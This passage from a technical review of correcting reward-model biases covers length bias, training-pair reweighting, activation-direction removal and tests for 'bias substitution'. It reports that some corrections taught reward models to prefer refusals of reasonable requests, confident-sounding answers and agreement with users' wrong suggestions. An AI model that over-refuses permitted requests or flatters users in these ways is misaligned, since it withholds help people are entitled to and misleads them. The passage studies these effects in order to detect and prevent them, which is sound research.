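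But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the correction often overshot. After correction, all four recent reward models preferred shorter answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On GSM8K maths questions, all five models preferred longer answers after correction, and one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

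The pooled correlation hides this because prompts differ in how long an answer they need. If a reward model scores answers to hard prompts lower, and those answers are long, the pooled figure mixes the effect of prompt difficulty with the model's length bias. ODIN's near-zero correlation has the same weakness.

The team then reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning. Five of them lowered true quality in at least one setting, counting the team's own retests. Twelve others improved a policy's answers, but their papers didn't report changes in a full list of other biases. The remaining 13 had no measurement of how the quality of a policy's answers changed. The published results for these last 25 corrections can't rule out substitution, though they don't show that it happened.

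### Reweighting can cause the same problem

A developer can also fight a bias by changing how much each existing training pair counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, do this in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, then sample many slightly different versions of its weights that still fit the training data well.
2. For each training pair, check whether the versions that fit it better also do better on each difficulty split of RM-Bench. This predicts how giving the pair more weight would affect that split.
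3. Calculate weights that should make the model worse on the Easy split, where style points to the better answer, and better on the Hard split, where it points to the worse one.
4. Retrain on the reweighted pairs. If a weight is negative, swap the chosen and rejected answers and use the weight's absolute value.

They applied this to 74,508 pairs from the Skywork collection and a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. Each figure below is the average accuracy over five runs.

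| Part of RM-Bench | Easy: before → after | Hard: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Safety, harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Safety, requests to answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

The average across all three splits barely changed (66.9% to 66.4%), and the RewardBench 2 score fell by only 1.4 points, but the effects differed greatly by domain. In chat, the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared, as intended. In code, it stayed the same. On safety requests that the model should answer, it reversed, and accuracy on the Easy split fell by 44.1 points.

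Some loss on Easy was intended, but not one this large. Accuracy on these requests also fell by 16.8 points on the Normal split, where both answers have the same style. The reward model seems to have lost part of its preference for long answers but gained a preference for refusals.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the loss to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer had more than twice as many words. A model trained on such pairs learns not to refuse reasonable requests, but it also learns to favor length. The method cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. It also swapped the labels in 27% of these pairs, which trained the model to prefer the refusal.

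When the team kept those 2,112 pairs at a weight of 1 and retrained, the drop on the Easy split shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3. The overall gain on Hard was still 14.6 points, and the drop on RewardBench 2 didn't change. This is strong evidence that the lower weights caused most of the drop on Easy, because the experiment changed only those weights. The problem was easy to fix once the team had found it, but they found it only because they looked at each domain separately.

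They also tried setting separate targets for each domain. This reduced the Easy loss on safety requests to 1.7 points without special treatment of refusals. But the overall gain on Hard fell to 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 rose to 4.3 points. The more detailed targets therefore moved some of the loss to a benchmark they didn't cover. The team had also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so it wasn't a fully independent check.

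Like this reweighting, augmentation can strengthen one bias while reducing another. If a developer adds many pairs in which a short answer beats a long one, and many of the short answers are refusals, the added pairs reward refusals as well as brevity. Counterfactual pairs carry a similar risk. If padding an answer also adds hedges, the rejected answers sound less certain than the chosen ones, and the reward model can learn to favour confidence.

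### Biases that remain in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of RewardBench 2. The two lead authors also worked on *Reward Bias Substitution*, so the two papers aren't independent. To test for length bias, the researchers padded correct answers to maths questions but not incorrect ones. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer equally often with or without the padding.

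The oldest model preferred padded answers. Several newer ones made the opposite error and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated to remove the preference for length. They also cite Bu and colleagues (2025), who observed that existing corrections for length often go too far and lead to poor downstream results. The GRPO experiment used one of the overcorrected models as its reward model, so the length penalty there may have added to a bias against long answers.

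A bias against expressions of doubt also persists. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with one. This bias rewards a policy for sounding confident, and a length penalty adds to that incentive because removing hedges also shortens an answer.

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion, then added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the rate at which models preferred the answer that agreed with it ranged from 24% for a recent model to 63% for the oldest. Another recent model did so 58% of the time.

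### Removing a direction inside the model

Fein and colleagues correct some of these biases without retraining. They give the reward model pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as padding, and record its internal activations. The average difference between the two groups gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then subtract the part of each activation $h$ that lies along it:

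$$h' = h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes everything along that direction. This reduced length and uncertainty biases, and position bias in some models. With all the corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 selection on GSM8K, the length correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

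The correction can also remove useful information. In another test, the team attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and measured how closely the reward model's preferred label matched its ability to answer the question.

| Reward model | No correction | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
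| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full removal doubled the first model's correlation (higher is better) but cut the other two models' correlations by more than half. A developer who chose the removal strength on one model and applied it to another could make the second much worse.

The method worked poorly on sycophancy. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones, or had other drawbacks. This is probably because agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer, so the model represents the useful and harmful kinds of agreement in similar ways.

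### Treating several biases or adapting the correction

One proposed way to avoid replacing one bias with another is to correct many at once. RRM is designed to do this without a list of cues, while Bharadwaj and colleagues pooled rewritten pairs for three named biases. Lamparth and colleagues argue that RRM's guarantee holds only under its causal assumptions, and that correcting a longer list of biases still leaves unlisted ones in place.

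Training on ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features, may be a better way to cover several cues. Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Moya and colleagues (2026) showing that, in a simplified setting, ties reduce reliance on those features without harming what the model learns about quality. A developer could vary length, confidence and formatting independently across the ties, so that no cue predicts another. But the theory assumes the answers are equally good, which is hard to guarantee with rewrites.

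Another approach is to choose the correction for each dataset. *BiasReducer* edits only the last layer of a reward model, which turns activations into a score. For each attribute on a list, it finds an edit that makes the score depend less on that attribute, and limits how much the edit may lower accuracy on held-out preference pairs. On a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how closely they vary with the reward and by how much their edits change the scores. It then applies the highest-ranked edit or combines several. The ranking doesn't need preference labels, but *BiasReducer* chooses the correction per dataset, so two prompts in the same dataset get the same correction even if only one calls for a long answer.

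Across five reward models, combining edits raised accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench by 8.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a single edit. Further training with an RRM-based procedure raised it by 4.2 points, and fine-tuning on constructed pairs that target named attributes raised it by 2.0. This is some evidence that editing several biases works better than augmentation for existing models. However, accuracy on the Hard split doesn't show whether a model ignores style or penalises it, because the better answer is always the plainer one.

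*BiasReducer* also comes closest to testing for substitution. Its evaluation used an edited reward model both to select answers and to train policies with GRPO, and another language model rated the results. Unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy both fell while quality stayed about the same. The ratings covered those two biases and quality in a policy's own answers, but not confidence, which rose in the GRPO experiment with the length penalty. Fein and colleagues checked best-of-N selection for length and quality but not for a full set of other biases. Wang and colleagues measured side effects across benchmark domains, which exposed the refusal problem, but they didn't report how a policy would behave with the reweighted model.

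### Checking for substitution

Best-of-N sampling is a first check that takes little compute. The developer samples one pool of answers per prompt, selects the answer that the old and new reward models each score highest, and compares the selections. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, and repeating the test with two starting policies from different model families. They also recommend reporting how much the correction changed the overall scale of the rewards, because a larger scale makes a policy move further from its starting point.

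The sample has to be large enough to detect modest changes. Detecting a rise in sycophancy from 30% to 34%, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, requires about 2,100 independent answers from each reward model. A test with 200 answers could easily miss it. If the picks look safe, a short reinforcement learning run is a harder test because the policy can produce answers that weren't in the pool.

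The test prompts should include cases where a good answer has the supposedly spurious cue. For length, these are requests for a detailed explanation and harmless requests where the alternative to a full answer is a brief refusal. For sycophancy, they are questions where the user is right, and for confidence, they are questions the policy can answer reliably. If the new reward model picks worse answers than the old one on these prompts, the correction is too strong there, even if the average bias across all prompts is close to zero.
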